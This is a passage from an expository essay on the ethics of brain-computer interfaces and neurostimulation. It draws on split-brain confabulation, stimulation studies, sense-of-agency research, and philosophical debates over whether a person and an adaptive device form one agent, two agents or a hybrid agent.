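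The same uncertainty makes it difficult to draft a broader definition of an act. A definition that covered every mental event that sets off a device would make people responsible for passing thoughts. Limiting it to deliberate attempts to operate the device would require courts to distinguish attempts from imagined actions, and the recording might not show the difference.

Rainey and colleagues imagine several ways that Nina, who relies on a BCI wheelchair, could injure a bystander with it. She is blameless if she sees him but cannot correct the chair in time, or if the interface malfunctions. She may be responsible if controlling the chair takes so much of her attention that she does not notice him, and she is responsible if she does not adequately account for the risk of hitting him.

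The woman's failure to cancel could fit any of these descriptions. Perhaps two seconds was too short, or she was already concentrating on her next sentence. If she knew that the decoder often turned bad news into good and she still didn't look at the screen, she has less of an excuse. A longer delay would give her a better chance to catch errors but would slow every conversation. Rainey and colleagues think that previewing each movement of a robotic arm could overburden the user and rule out urgent action.

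They would also judge Nina, who needs her wheelchair to live as she wants to, more leniently than Rick, who could walk but drives the same kind of wheelchair for fun. Nina and Rick may have exactly the same control, so this difference in judgment must come from their reasons for taking the risk.

Whether "the news is great" was the woman's own statement is a further question. For Maslen and Rainey, someone owns the content of synthetic speech if she would endorse it on reflection, knowing that the device had influenced it. She might endorse it because it fits her values, desires and beliefs, or for other reasons she can give. The woman would reject the sentence at once, so she does not own it. If she could have foreseen the error, she might still be responsible for producing the sentence without deserving blame for its content.

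A user can also own an output over which they had little control. Smith seems to own the carrot suggestion, since he chose it, liked it and accepted responsibility for what he sends. But Maslen and Rainey's test gives an awkward result for the voiced rehearsal. Suppose the woman had been silently telling her sister "you never help", which she sincerely believes but had decided not to say. She would endorse the content, so by their test she owns it, even though the decision to keep quiet was hers too. Endorsing a sentence is different from endorsing the act of saying it, and a speech device can voice a sentence when its user endorses only the content.

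A user's endorsement of the AI's output may itself depend on the AI. Maslen and Rainey point out that people sometimes learn what they think by hearing themselves speak, so a fluent prediction of what a user wants to say could shape the opinion the user then checks it against.

The device can also influence a user before she says anything. Rainey (2023), in *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices*, argues that experienced users may choose words that their device handles well. If the device confuses certain consonants, or its language model was trained on a different dialect, a user may rephrase what she wants to say. The output would then match the words she attempted, so she would have nothing to veto and a log comparing the two would show no error, even though she would have chosen different words without the device.

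## Why people's accounts of their own actions can mislead

If a device's logs show no error, an investigator may have little to go on except the user's account of why she acted. Most people give such accounts sincerely and without hesitation. Some of the clearest evidence that a sincere account can be wrong comes from patients in whom surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain.

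### The claw and the shovel

The corpus callosum is a thick bundle of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to treat severe epilepsy that drugs do not control, an operation called a callosotomy. After recovery, patients seem almost unaffected in daily life, and only special tests reveal what they have lost.

The tests exploit the layout of the visual system. Each hemisphere receives what lies on the opposite side of the point a person is looking at, and the corpus callosum normally passes that information to the other hemisphere. As Funnell, Corballis and Gazzaniga explain in *Cortical and Subcortical Interhemispheric Interactions Following Partial and Complete Callosotomy*, researchers ask a patient to look at a cross in the middle of a screen, then flash a picture to one side of it. If the flash ends before the eyes can move (it lasted 150 milliseconds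 in one of their experiments), only one hemisphere receives the picture. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech, and each hemisphere controls the fingers of the opposite hand. After a flash on the left, a patient therefore typically says he saw nothing, but he can point to a matching object with his left hand.

In the late 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux used this method to find out how a patient would explain an action that began in his nonspeaking hemisphere. Gazzaniga describes the test in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998). The researchers showed a chicken's claw to the patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, then asked him to pick related pictures from a set. He correctly pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left.

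They then asked him why he had chosen the shovel. The hemisphere that controlled his speech had no information about the snow, but instead of saying that he didn't know, he replied, as *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* quotes him, "Oh, that's simple. The chicken claw goes with the chicken", and added that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He gave the false second half of this answer as easily as the true first half.

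A patient known as P.S., whose right hemisphere could read, made a similar mistake. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) recounts that he stood up when the words "stand up" appeared on his left. When the experimenter asked why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a mechanism that constantly looks for the reasons behind events, including the person's own behaviour, and supplies an explanation even when it has no access to the real cause. He also cites a guessing game in which a light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time, in random order. People look for a pattern and guess correctly only 68% of the time, the score expected from guessing "top" on a random 80% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Split-brain patients' right hemispheres always guess "top", which scores 80%. Their left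 hemispheres search for a sequence, and the patients always offer a theory about it when an experimenter asks.

### Other readings of the same cases

LeDoux and colleagues recall that the researchers first turned to cognitive dissonance, the theory that people find it stressful when events do not match their expectations and try to reduce the mismatch. On this account, P.S. noticed his body doing something he had not started, and giving a reason for it made that less disturbing. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* instead attributes the behaviour to a difference in how well the two hemispheres tolerate an open question.

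Another, simpler explanation is that the patient could see he was pointing to a shovel, knew about the claw, and worked out a connection, as a bystander with the same information might have done. On this reading, he mistook a guess about himself for knowledge. This explanation requires no special mechanism in the left hemisphere, and it predicts that people with intact brains will make the same mistake whenever they cannot detect what influenced them.

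Patients sometimes disown what their left hand does instead of finding a reason for it. Funnell and colleagues note that soon after surgery, some patients have an "alien hand", which seems to behave as if another person controlled it.

The speaking hemisphere may also know more about what appears on the left than was once thought. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, report that patients can say whether and where something appeared anywhere in their field of view. When earlier patients said they saw nothing, they may have meant that they could not identify or name what had appeared. The man with the shovel may have known that something had flashed on his left, but his explanation did not mention snow.

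The split-brain evidence comes from very few people. According to Discover's *the last of the split brain patients*, about a dozen patients have been the subject of many studies. All of them had severe epilepsy, which may have reorganised their brains before surgery. Gazzaniga came to regard his first three patients as unusual because their right hemispheres understood words, which most people's do not, and the "stand up" test depends on that ability. The operations also varied in how completely they cut the fibres between the hemispheres. A scan of one of Funnell and colleagues' patients five years after surgery showed that some fibres had survived. When "break" appeared on one side and "fast" on the other, she drew a breakfast, while a patient with a complete cut never combined such words.

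These limits weaken general claims about what each hemisphere does, but they matter less to an investigator who only needs to know whether a fluent, sincere explanation can be false. How often such explanations are false in people with intact brains is a separate question.

### Movements caused by an electrode

In callosotomy patients, the hidden cause of an action is another part of the patient's own brain, whereas with electrical stimulation it is a current that someone else controls.

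The physiologist José Delgado stimulated a patient's internal capsule, a band of fibres deep in the brain, and the man's head and body turned. *Mind control 1965*, an informal retelling, says that the man could not tell when the current was on and always gave a good reason for turning, such as looking for his slippers, hearing a noise or feeling restless. *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* (D'Ostilio and Garraux, 2012), citing Delgado's 1969 book, also says that the movements felt spontaneous to the patient, but adds that he fought to control them. That struggle is hard to reconcile with the everyday reasons in the first account. The case is famous, but the accounts are too inconsistent for it to be strong evidence on its own.

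Other patients disowned the movements that the current caused. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the brains of awake epilepsy patients to find areas he should not remove. The textbook chapter *brain stimulation* quotes a woman whose leg moved when he stimulated her motor cortex: "my leg moved itself." Another of Delgado's patients clenched his fist despite trying to resist, and told Delgado that the electricity was stronger than his will.

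Electrodes can also produce the intention without the movement. In *Movement intention after parietal cortex stimulation in humans*, Desmurget and colleagues (2009) stimulated the brains of seven patients during awake surgery. Stimulating the right inferior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong desire to move their left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the same region on the left side made them want to move their lips and talk. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved, although their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients move their mouths and limbs, but they firmly denied having moved.

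Premotor stimulation can also keep people from noticing that they have stopped moving. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, the current stopped patients' movement during a hand task, and they did not notice. Stimulating an area that handles touch also stopped the hand, but those patients knew they had stopped.

Some desires to move don't feel like one's own. National Geographic's *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* reports that Desmurget's patients spontaneously used words such as "will" and "desire". By contrast, when Itzhak Fried stimulated the supplementary motor area in 1991, his patients felt irrepressible urges that seemed to go beyond their own will.

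One explanation of these differences draws on *The Forward Model*, which proposes that the brain predicts the sensory results of each movement it commands and compares them with what happens. If the two match, the movement feels self-produced. This would also explain why people find their own touch less ticklish than someone else's. Current in the motor cortex moves a leg without the usual prediction, so the leg seems to move by itself. Current in the parietal cortex may create only the prediction, which could be why Desmurget's patients thought they had moved.

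Delgado's patient fits this account less well, because nothing suggests that the current gave him a prediction. The kind of movement may have mattered. In *Physical Control of the Mind*, Delgado describes cats that licked when he stimulated one part of the cortex. An awake cat would look for something to lick and walk towards the experimenter's hand. Stimulating some other sites only made a limb bend in a stereotyped way. A slow turn of the head and body, unlike a twitching leg, looks like a search, so a person who finds himself turning this way can easily think of something he might be looking for.

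D'Ostilio and Garraux argue that the feeling of intention comes from the brain's preparation for movement and does not cause actions. Stimulation studies do not establish this. Electrical current in the visual cortex can make someone see a star that is not there, but people usually see stars because stars are there. Similarly, producing an intention with an electrode does not settle whether ordinary intentions cause actions. The evidence about particular brain sites is also thin. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* points out that one of Desmurget's patients had a tumour near the stimulated area, which may have reorganised the cortex there.

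Another experiment described in D'Ostilio and Garraux's review is closer to using an adaptive device. Brasil-Neto and colleagues applied magnetic pulses over the motor cortex of healthy people who were choosing between two alternatives. The pulses biased their choices, but the participants still felt they were choosing freely.

### Measuring the feeling of control

Researchers measure the sense of agency in two main ways. They ask people whether, or how strongly, they felt in control. They also measure intentional binding, the tendency to judge a voluntary act and its effect as closer together in time than they were.

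Suppose a woman presses a key while watching a fast clock, and a tone follows 250 milliseconds later. When she only presses the key or only hears the tone, she judges the time correctly. When the key press produces the tone, she places the press 15 milliseconds too late and the tone 45 milliseconds too early. The interval therefore seems to last 190 milliseconds, and the 60-millisecond reduction is called binding. The standard finding is that the interval does not shrink when a machine moves the person's finger. Because nobody asks her about control, she is unlikely to adjust her answers to seem more in charge.

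The two measures can agree. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* found that as a machine took over more of a task, people judged the interval between act and effect to be longer and rated their control lower.

Critics, notably the psychologist Marc Buehner, argue that binding comes from believing that one event caused another, whether or not anyone intended it. Buehner found that people also perceived the interval as shorter when a machine pressed the key. If he is right, binding shows that the woman connects the key press with the tone, which a bystander could do too. The automation study doesn't settle this, because a person who has less control over a task usually also does less to cause the result.

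*Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that could separate intention from movement because the participant was paralysed. A brain implant detected when he intended to close his hand, and electrical stimulation of his forearm then closed it around a ball. A tone sounded 300 milliseconds later. The researchers could also close his hand when he did not intend to close it, or detect his intention and leave the hand still.

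The participant judged all the events to be earlier than they were, possibly because of his injury or his long experience with the implant. But he placed an intended movement 526 milliseconds before its true time and an unintended one only 355 milliseconds before. Intending a movement seems to have made him judge it to be about 170 milliseconds closer to the intention. When no movement followed, he dated the intention about 200 milliseconds earlier than when one did. People's memory of when they decided may therefore depend partly on what happened next, although he did these trials in separate blocks and may have known what to expect.

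### When the feedback is false

Brain-computer interfaces let researchers change the result of an action while the person does the same thing. Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, trained 15 healthy people to move a cursor left or right by imagining clenching their left or right hand. Sometimes the cursor lagged behind the decoded signal, moved the opposite way, or moved at random regardless of the person's brain activity. After each trial, participants said whether they had felt in control.

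In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) worked with a paralysed man with a brain implant. When he attempted a hand movement, they gave him feedback of either that movement or its opposite, which he saw on a virtual hand and felt through muscle stimulation at the same time.

| Experiment | Feedback | Trials on which people reported control |
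|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Cursor follows the signal at once | 84% |
| Evans and colleagues | Cursor follows after 3.75 seconds | 58% |
| Evans and colleagues | Cursor moves at random | 39% |
| Evans and colleagues | Cursor moves the opposite way | 20–34% |
| Serino and colleagues | Seen and felt movements both correct | 100% |
| Serino and colleagues | Only the felt movement correct | 69% |
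| Serino and colleagues | Only the seen movement correct | 52% |
| Serino and colleagues | Both opposite | 8% |

Evans's participants produced equally good brain signals in every condition, so the differences came from what they saw. The best predictor of a "yes" was how much of the time the cursor moved in the direction they intended. Once Evans and colleagues took that into account, the quality of a person's own signals explained almost none of the remaining variation. When the reversal happened to correct someone's poor signals, that person tended to feel in control. A copilot that steers a cursor to the right target could have the same effect, and its user might credit herself with the machine's corrections.

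Users may feel more in control after only a small improvement in apparent success. *Mine Works Better* describes an experiment in which people operated a robotic body. When the researchers added false successes that raised the apparent success rate from 80% to 90%, average ratings of agency rose from 3.1 to 4.6 out of 7. In another study, flattering feedback also affected people's real skill, improving it in those who had been doing badly and reducing it in those who had been doing well.

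Whether people claim an action as their own can depend on their brain activity before it as well as on its outcome. Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, reanalysed the trials in which Serino's participant saw one movement and felt another. The timing of a slow rhythm in his motor cortex, about a quarter of a second before his hand moved, helped predict whether he would claim the movement as his own.

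### Reasons for a choice nobody made

People with intact brains and no device attached also explain choices they did not make. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

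Like the man with the shovel, these participants saw a result they took to be their own and found reasons that fitted it. The experiment shows that someone can give a convincing reason without having used it to choose, but it does not prove that the participants' explanations of their real choices were false. Choosing between two strangers' faces also matters little to most people, so the experiment does not show that they would miss a swap in a decision they cared about. Some may also have noticed the swap and been too polite to say so.

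### What "I decided" is worth

A sincere "I decided" is good evidence that the person experienced making a decision, but only weak evidence about what caused the decision. As a rough illustration, people in Evans and colleagues' study said they were in control of a cursor on 84% of trials when it followed their brain signals at once and on 39% when it moved at random. If an investigator initially thinks the two kinds of trial equally likely, a user's statement that she was in control raises the probability that the cursor followed her signals from 50% to 0.84/(0.84 + 0.39), or about 68%. That leaves about a 32% chance that the cursor moved at random.

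In many conditions, people are right about what they do. The same calculation gives 93% for Serino and colleagues' clearest trials, in which both kinds of feedback were correct or both were opposite. Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, likewise found that people with better control of a robotic hand felt more agency over it.

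Self-reports seem most reliable when the result comes quickly, the person can perceive it clearly, and any interference works against her goal. A user whose cursor goes left when she wants it to go right will usually know something is wrong. She is much less likely to notice a machine's influence when it moves the cursor where she wanted or offers something she is content to accept. Designers generally want AI components to help in this way, so users' reports may be least informative when the system is working well.

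The reliability of an account also depends on what the investigator asks. The man with the shovel could correctly say which card he had pointed to, and went wrong only in explaining why. The doctor who approved the software's draft can probably report accurately that she read it, changed a phrase and felt confident. If asked why she chose the treatment, she can build a good argument from the scans on her screen, whether or not she reasoned that way before approving the draft.

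## One agent, two agents or a joint agent

When a split-brain patient wrongly explains what his left hand did, he may be one person who is mistaken about himself, or one agent in his head may be mistaken about what another did. Researchers have disagreed about this since the 1960s, and their arguments help show what it would take for a person and a device to count as one agent.

### Two minds in one head

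The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter (2018), in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, describes a test by the neuroscientist Roger Sperry. A dollar sign flashes to the left of the point a patient is looking at, and a question mark flashes to the right. He says he saw a question mark. He then closes his eyes, uses his left hand to draw what he saw, and produces a dollar sign. When the experimenter asks what he has drawn, he says a question mark and corrects himself only after opening his eyes.

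On the two-minds reading, one thinker saw the dollar sign and drew it, while another saw the question mark and did the talking. Another experiment seems to show the two cooperating. Researchers flashed a digit on a patient's left and had him guess it aloud, while his left hand pointed up or down to signal a higher or lower guess. He eventually said the right number. But as de Haan and colleagues point out, a single agent who knew the digit and had trouble naming it might behave the same way.

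In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues argued that a split brain has divided perception but undivided consciousness. Their patient was better at matching a picture to another picture when it appeared on his left, and better at matching a picture to a word when it appeared on his right, so his hemispheres were processing the pictures differently. But he did equally well whether he answered with his left hand, his right hand or his voice. If a separate agent controlled his speech, that agent should have done badly with pictures that only the other agent had seen. *Visual integration across fixation* adds that a split-brain patient can't automatically integrate what appears on the two sides, but can still do so deliberately. It interprets this to mean that the conscious mind is unified while unconscious processing is divided.

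Two agents could also look like one if they shared enough information. Some connections below the cortex survive split-brain surgery, and each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. Patients also cue themselves. In Schechter's example, a patient might trace C-A-T on the back of his right hand with a left finger, so that the speaking hemisphere can feel the word.

The dispute is still open. At a March 2026 symposium listed in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), Edward de Haan reported that how patients responded made no difference, even on trials where they were highly confident. Michael Miller had given a version of Pinto's task to new patients while tracking their eyes, and found no sign of unified control. An earlier review that de Haan wrote with researchers from both camps suggests a more decisive test. Each of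 four options would be paired with a different activity. A patient would choose an option freely by imagining its activity, and a scanner would read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres are two independent agents, their choices should often differ.

### Two thinkers, one person

Many people find it plausible that a split-brain patient has two minds, that he is one person, and that each person has exactly one mind. These claims cannot all be true. Most philosophers reject one of the claims about the patient, but Schechter rejects the claim that each person has exactly one mind.

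Her case for two minds, which she summarises in The Brains Blog's *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, depends on how mental states affect each other. Suppose a woman believes that her hairbrush is under the bed, so she looks there and sees it. Her belief caused her to see the brush only indirectly, through the action of looking. Seeing the brush then directly causes her to believe that it is there. For Schechter, thinking consists of direct interactions like the one between seeing and believing. After a complete callosotomy, these interactions mostly happen within a single hemisphere. What the right hemisphere sees does not directly produce a belief in the left, so Sperry's patient had to draw the dollar sign and look at the drawing. Each hemisphere must also be able to think without the other, and Schechter argues that it can, because people who have lost a whole hemisphere still think.

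Schechter nevertheless counts one person, because the two thinkers cannot tell themselves apart. People ordinarily distinguish themselves from others by the one body they feel from the inside and move at will, but these two share a body. As she writes on The Brains Blog, the thinker that speaks says "I" about anything either of them does. She also holds that persons must be able to see themselves as objects of one another's judgment, and neither thinker can feel embarrassed in front of the other.

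If a patient never notices a second thinker, there may not be one. Schechter answers that there would be little to notice, since each thinker would observe only that its body sometimes acts against its intentions. People struggling with addiction constantly experience this, and they wonder what is wrong with them rather than whether someone else is there. Patients' reports therefore do not refute her view, but they cannot support it either.

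By Schechter's standard, the imagined doctor and her software interact as two separate parties do, because the program affects the doctor's beliefs only through what she sees. A stimulator interacts more directly, since it can change a patient's mood without the patient perceiving anything. But direct interaction does not automatically produce a single mind. Schechter discusses the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan, whose brains are joined at the thalamus. There is some evidence that one twin can see what the other is looking at, yet Schechter has no doubt that they are two thinkers. A stimulator also fails her requirement that each thinker be able to perceive, want and decide by itself. Her account would therefore probably treat the patient as one thinker with a device in the brain.

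### What a centimetre of fibres can do

If integration makes one agent out of two parts, it matters how much connection the parts need to be integrated. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025) scanned adults whose corpus callosum, which connects the brain's hemispheres, had been completely or partly cut. After a complete cut, the usual coordination between activity in the two hemispheres broke down widely. Patients who had kept some fibres at the back retained it, including a man called BT who had only about a centimetre of the structure left. An intact corpus callosum contains about 250 million fibres (Fernandez, 2025, *New findings in split-brain science*).

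*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared BT with three patients whose callosotomies were complete. In the tests below, one hemisphere receives the information and the other has to respond.

| Test | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying how many fingers appear on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Showing on one hand where the other was touched | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
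| Naming an object held in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

All four patients did well on versions of these tasks that needed only one hemisphere. Bekir and colleagues had expected BT to pass the visual test and fail the others, because anatomists associate the fibres he kept with vision. The numbers are small, and NR named only one object fewer than BT, but the difference on the touch test is hard to dismiss.

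BT's result may have taken years to develop. The researchers first tested him almost six years after his operation, whereas some earlier patients with similar remnants had shown partial disconnection when tested within six months of theirs. His brain may have rerouted signals through the surviving fibres. Alternatively, his remnant may have exceeded some necessary minimum size.

Integration, then, need not increase with the size of the connection. Counting electrodes or measuring how much data passes between a person and a device won't show how closely the two are integrated. But this doesn't mean that any thin link is enough, because BT's hemispheres had developed together for 22 years before the operation, and a brain and a stimulator have not.

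Coordinated activity does not prove integration either. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026), in *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, showed 15 minutes of film to eight patients, six of whom had complete cuts. Activity in their two hemispheres was more synchronised during the film than at rest, apparently because both hemispheres were following it. A doctor and a program can likewise agree without either influencing the other.

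How many minds BT has depends partly on which theory of consciousness is right. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. At the 2026 symposium, Christof Koch said the theory predicts that as a surgeon cuts through the corpus callosum, severing a few more fibres will at some point turn one mind into two. He thinks the new results support this. De Haan and colleagues describe a rival theory in which a mind can stay unified without integrating its information, so even a complete cut might leave one mind.

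### Three ways to count a person and a stimulator

In *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) ask how many agents there are when an implanted device chooses its own output. They imagine a patient, X, who receives a closed-loop stimulator for depression. Her doctors tell her that its algorithm will learn and adjust, and that it is meant to act on her serotonin system, as her antidepressants did. Some months later, the device detects the start of a depressive episode and for the first time stimulates the dopamine circuits involved in reward. The episode never develops, but X becomes impulsive, less able to control herself, and euphoric, as if she had taken a drug.

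Tesink and colleagues suggest that this could infringe her rights over her own mind. She did agree to a device that adapts, but they compare it to a surgeon who has permission to remove an ovarian cyst and, during the operation, decides to perform a second procedure that isn't urgent. Permission for one intervention does not cover whatever else the surgeon thinks useful. Whether the *device* infringes X's rights depends on a further argument:

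1. People hold rights against mental interference only against other moral agents. Lightning that sets off a seizure infringes no right, and neither does someone who upsets herself by recalling a trauma.
2. A closed-loop device can be a moral agent, at least in a minimal sense.
3. A device that is a separate moral agent can therefore infringe its user's rights if it goes beyond what she agreed to.
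4. A device that has become part of the user's own agency is not another agent.
5. Such a device therefore cannot infringe her rights, whatever it does to her mind.

The verdict on X's euphoria then depends on how she and the device are related.

| Relation | What it means | Does the device infringe X's rights? |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | X and the device act separately, and the device affects her as another person might | Yes, if her consent did not cover the change |
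| One agent | The device is part of X's agency, like the processes in her own brain | No more than an unwanted memory does |
| Hybrid agent | X and the device are two agents that sometimes act as one | Only if they were acting separately at the time |

### Can a stimulator be a moral agent?

Tesink and colleagues adopt a low standard for moral agency. Following the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, they count a system as a minimal moral agent if it operates without another agent's control, interacts with its surroundings, adapts, and does things that matter morally. It does not have to be conscious or deserve blame. They assume this standard for the sake of the argument and acknowledge that many philosophers require more.

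One of Tesink and colleagues' own examples shows the difficulty. A cat urinates in a tank of drinking water, and a person who drinks from it becomes delirious. They say that the cat infringes no right, because only agents that can follow moral rules can infringe rights. But a cat is autonomous, interactive and adaptive, and making someone delirious matters morally. If the cat is excluded because it cannot follow moral rules, a stimulator designed only to reduce a signal associated with depression should be excluded too.

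A defender could turn to John Sullins's stricter definition, which also requires a social role with responsibilities towards others. A medical device arguably has such a role, unlike a stray cat. But a device can perform a role without having duties to anyone, and Porter and colleagues, who distinguished the senses of responsibility, assign no duties to AI components. It is hard to see what a right against the device would mean if the device has no duty to respect it.

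Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*, distinguish autonomous devices from others by whether they learn. They would not call a device autonomous if it stimulates whenever brain activity crosses a threshold, since a thermostat does much the same. If a device learns from the patient's data and its engineers can no longer fully predict what it will do, they think it has some autonomy and seems to meet their criteria for moral agency. By this standard, current adaptive stimulators for Parkinson's disease are not agents, so the case for device agency is about future devices. Unpredictability is also poor evidence of agency, because nobody can predict a roulette wheel, so their argument has to rest mostly on the learning.

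If the device is not a moral agent, a person may still have infringed X's rights. Tesink and colleagues doubt that the designer or the doctor did, because neither controlled the stimulation when it changed. But someone who implants a device knowing it may go beyond what the patient agreed to seems a more natural candidate than the device.

### Does absorbing the device remove the wrong?

The case for treating X and her device as one agent is that, if the device helps to produce many of her moods and intentions, it resembles the parts of her brain that do the same without her noticing. Tesink and colleagues cite Glannon, who makes the same comparison. They also cite Kellmeyer and colleagues, who ask whether a person's autonomy should extend to the algorithm but leave the question open, and who worry that the person's autonomy may shrink as the device's grows.

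The one-agent view has the uncomfortable implication that the more thoroughly a device shapes X's mind, the stronger the case for calling it part of her and the weaker her claim against it. Tesink and colleagues accept that rights may stop applying once the device counts as part of her, and suggest that other safeguards might have to replace them.

The result is narrower than it looks, because a device can be part of someone's agency in one respect and not in another. For months, X's stimulator steadied her mood as she had agreed, and she may have come to rely on that as she relies on her memory. The euphoria came from a pattern of stimulation that was new to her and was not part of her plans. Someone could accept the earlier stimulation as part of her agency and still regard the later change as something the device did to her.

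Tesink and colleagues also argue that even if people do hold rights against themselves, a person who interferes with her own mind implicitly gives up her right not to be interfered with. That is plausible when she does something on purpose, such as getting drunk, but less so for X, who did not choose the new stimulation or know about it.

Treating the stimulator as part of X would also strengthen her rights against everyone else. A manufacturer that changed the stimulator's software without asking her would be tampering with X herself, not just her property.

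Schechter's work suggests that the number of agents may not be what matters. On her account, a split-brain patient contains two agents but is one person. If the agent that controls the patient's left hand startles the one that speaks, few people would say that it has infringed the other's rights. Finding two agents in X's head would therefore not show that one can wrong the other. The device would also have to be a party to whom moral demands apply, and its separateness from X does not establish that.

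### Conditions for an extended mind

A defender of the one-agent view also has to explain why X's actions are hers when the device produces the mental states that cause them. On the standard theory of action, an event is someone's action only if her own mental states cause it in the right way. Tesink and colleagues note that the device's states might therefore have to count as hers, but they leave that question aside.

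The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed an answer for a simpler device in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and sets off, as someone else would remember it and set off. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for others. They mention four features that make this plausible:

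- Otto consistently uses the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They are unsure whether the last is strictly necessary, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

X's stimulator is always with her, but it meets these conditions poorly. She does not consult it, it gives her no information to accept, and she never accepted the new pattern of stimulation. The conditions concern how a person uses something, so it makes no difference that the stimulator is inside her skull.

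The doctor's software comes closer to meeting the conditions. She uses it for every patient, its draft is on her screen, and she approves most drafts almost automatically. It clearly fails only the condition about past acceptance, because she has never seen the draft's conclusion before. If that condition is unnecessary, approving drafts without thinking would help to make the software part of her mind, although the same habit makes her useless as a check on it. Clark and Chalmers's conditions are much less convincing for a system that reaches new conclusions than for a store of things a person already believes.

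### Acting together without knowing the plan

Hybrid agency is meant to explain close cooperation between a person and a device without making the device part of the person. Sara Goering and colleagues call one version relational agency. As Tesink and colleagues report it, people often need others to recognise their intentions and help carry them out, and a neural device can be "a supportive helper" in doing so. This fits a speech interface that turns a paralysed man's attempts to talk into words, but not X's euphoria, which carried out no intention of hers. The idea is more useful for judging whether a device is helping than for deciding how many agents there are, since a good helper can remain a separate agent.

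Philosophers who study collective action usually hold that helping someone is not enough to make an action joint. On Michael Bratman's influential account, two people who paint a house together each intend that *they* paint it, and each intends to do so through plans that fit together. These intentions must also be common knowledge between them. If one person insists on painting the house all red and the other insists on all blue, they do not share an intention, even if both are painting.

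Tesink and colleagues doubt that X and her stimulator could meet the last requirement. The device tracks her brain activity, so it might in a loose sense register her intentions, but she cannot know what it is about to do. Her doctor may not know either, because the algorithm is opaque and keeps changing.

Knowing the general plan could be enough for X to act jointly with her device. Two people can carry a sofa together without knowing each other's every movement, and X knew that the device was supposed to steady her mood by acting on her serotonin system. While it did that, it was at least following a plan she understood and had agreed to. When it switched to her reward circuits, it left that plan, so on this view they were no longer acting together and the change could count as interference. This gives the hybrid view a criterion it otherwise lacks for when X and the device act as one.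 But X may have shared the plan with her doctors rather than with the device, which would then be their instrument, since nothing in the case shows that the device intended that it and X do anything together.

Better displays would solve only part of the problem. Kellmeyer and colleagues describe a traffic light that shows an epilepsy patient her current risk of a seizure, so that she can get off a ladder or stop cycling. The light shows the state of her brain, but a shared plan would also require her to know how the device will respond to that state. A clinician could explain a simple stimulator's thresholds and what happens when her brain activity crosses them, but if the device uses a learning algorithm, a correct explanation may be out of date a month later.

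The doctor has one advantage over X, because she can read the draft before anything happens to the patient. But because of the filter, she and her software could jointly intend at most a conclusion about the scans on her screen, even if a program can share an intention with a person.

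## Whether a changed preference is the person's own

Ruth, the fictional cancer patient whose stimulator lowers her mood, wants one operation when the device is on and a different one when it is off. Her surgeons want to know which choice is authentic, meaning her own. Knowing how many agents are involved would not help them, because Ruth may be a single agent even though her choice changes. Philosophers disagree about what makes a trait, value or choice authentic.

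Ruth is competent in both states, so competence can't determine whether her changed preference is her own. Autonomy, the capacity to run one's life by one's own decisions, is different from both competence and having wishes of one's own. A patient may have wishes that are entirely her own but be unable to act on any of them.

Personal identity is also a separate matter. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, distinguishes being the same individual over time from being the same kind of person. On one theory, someone remains the same individual as long as the same human animal is alive. Derek Parfit instead required overlapping chains of memories, intentions, beliefs and desires, in which a person keeps, over any day, at least half as many connections as nearly everyone does. Deep brain stimulation is very unlikely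 to break these chains. Patients who say they have become a different person seem to mean that their character has changed, and a changed character can still be authentic.

### Five accounts of authenticity

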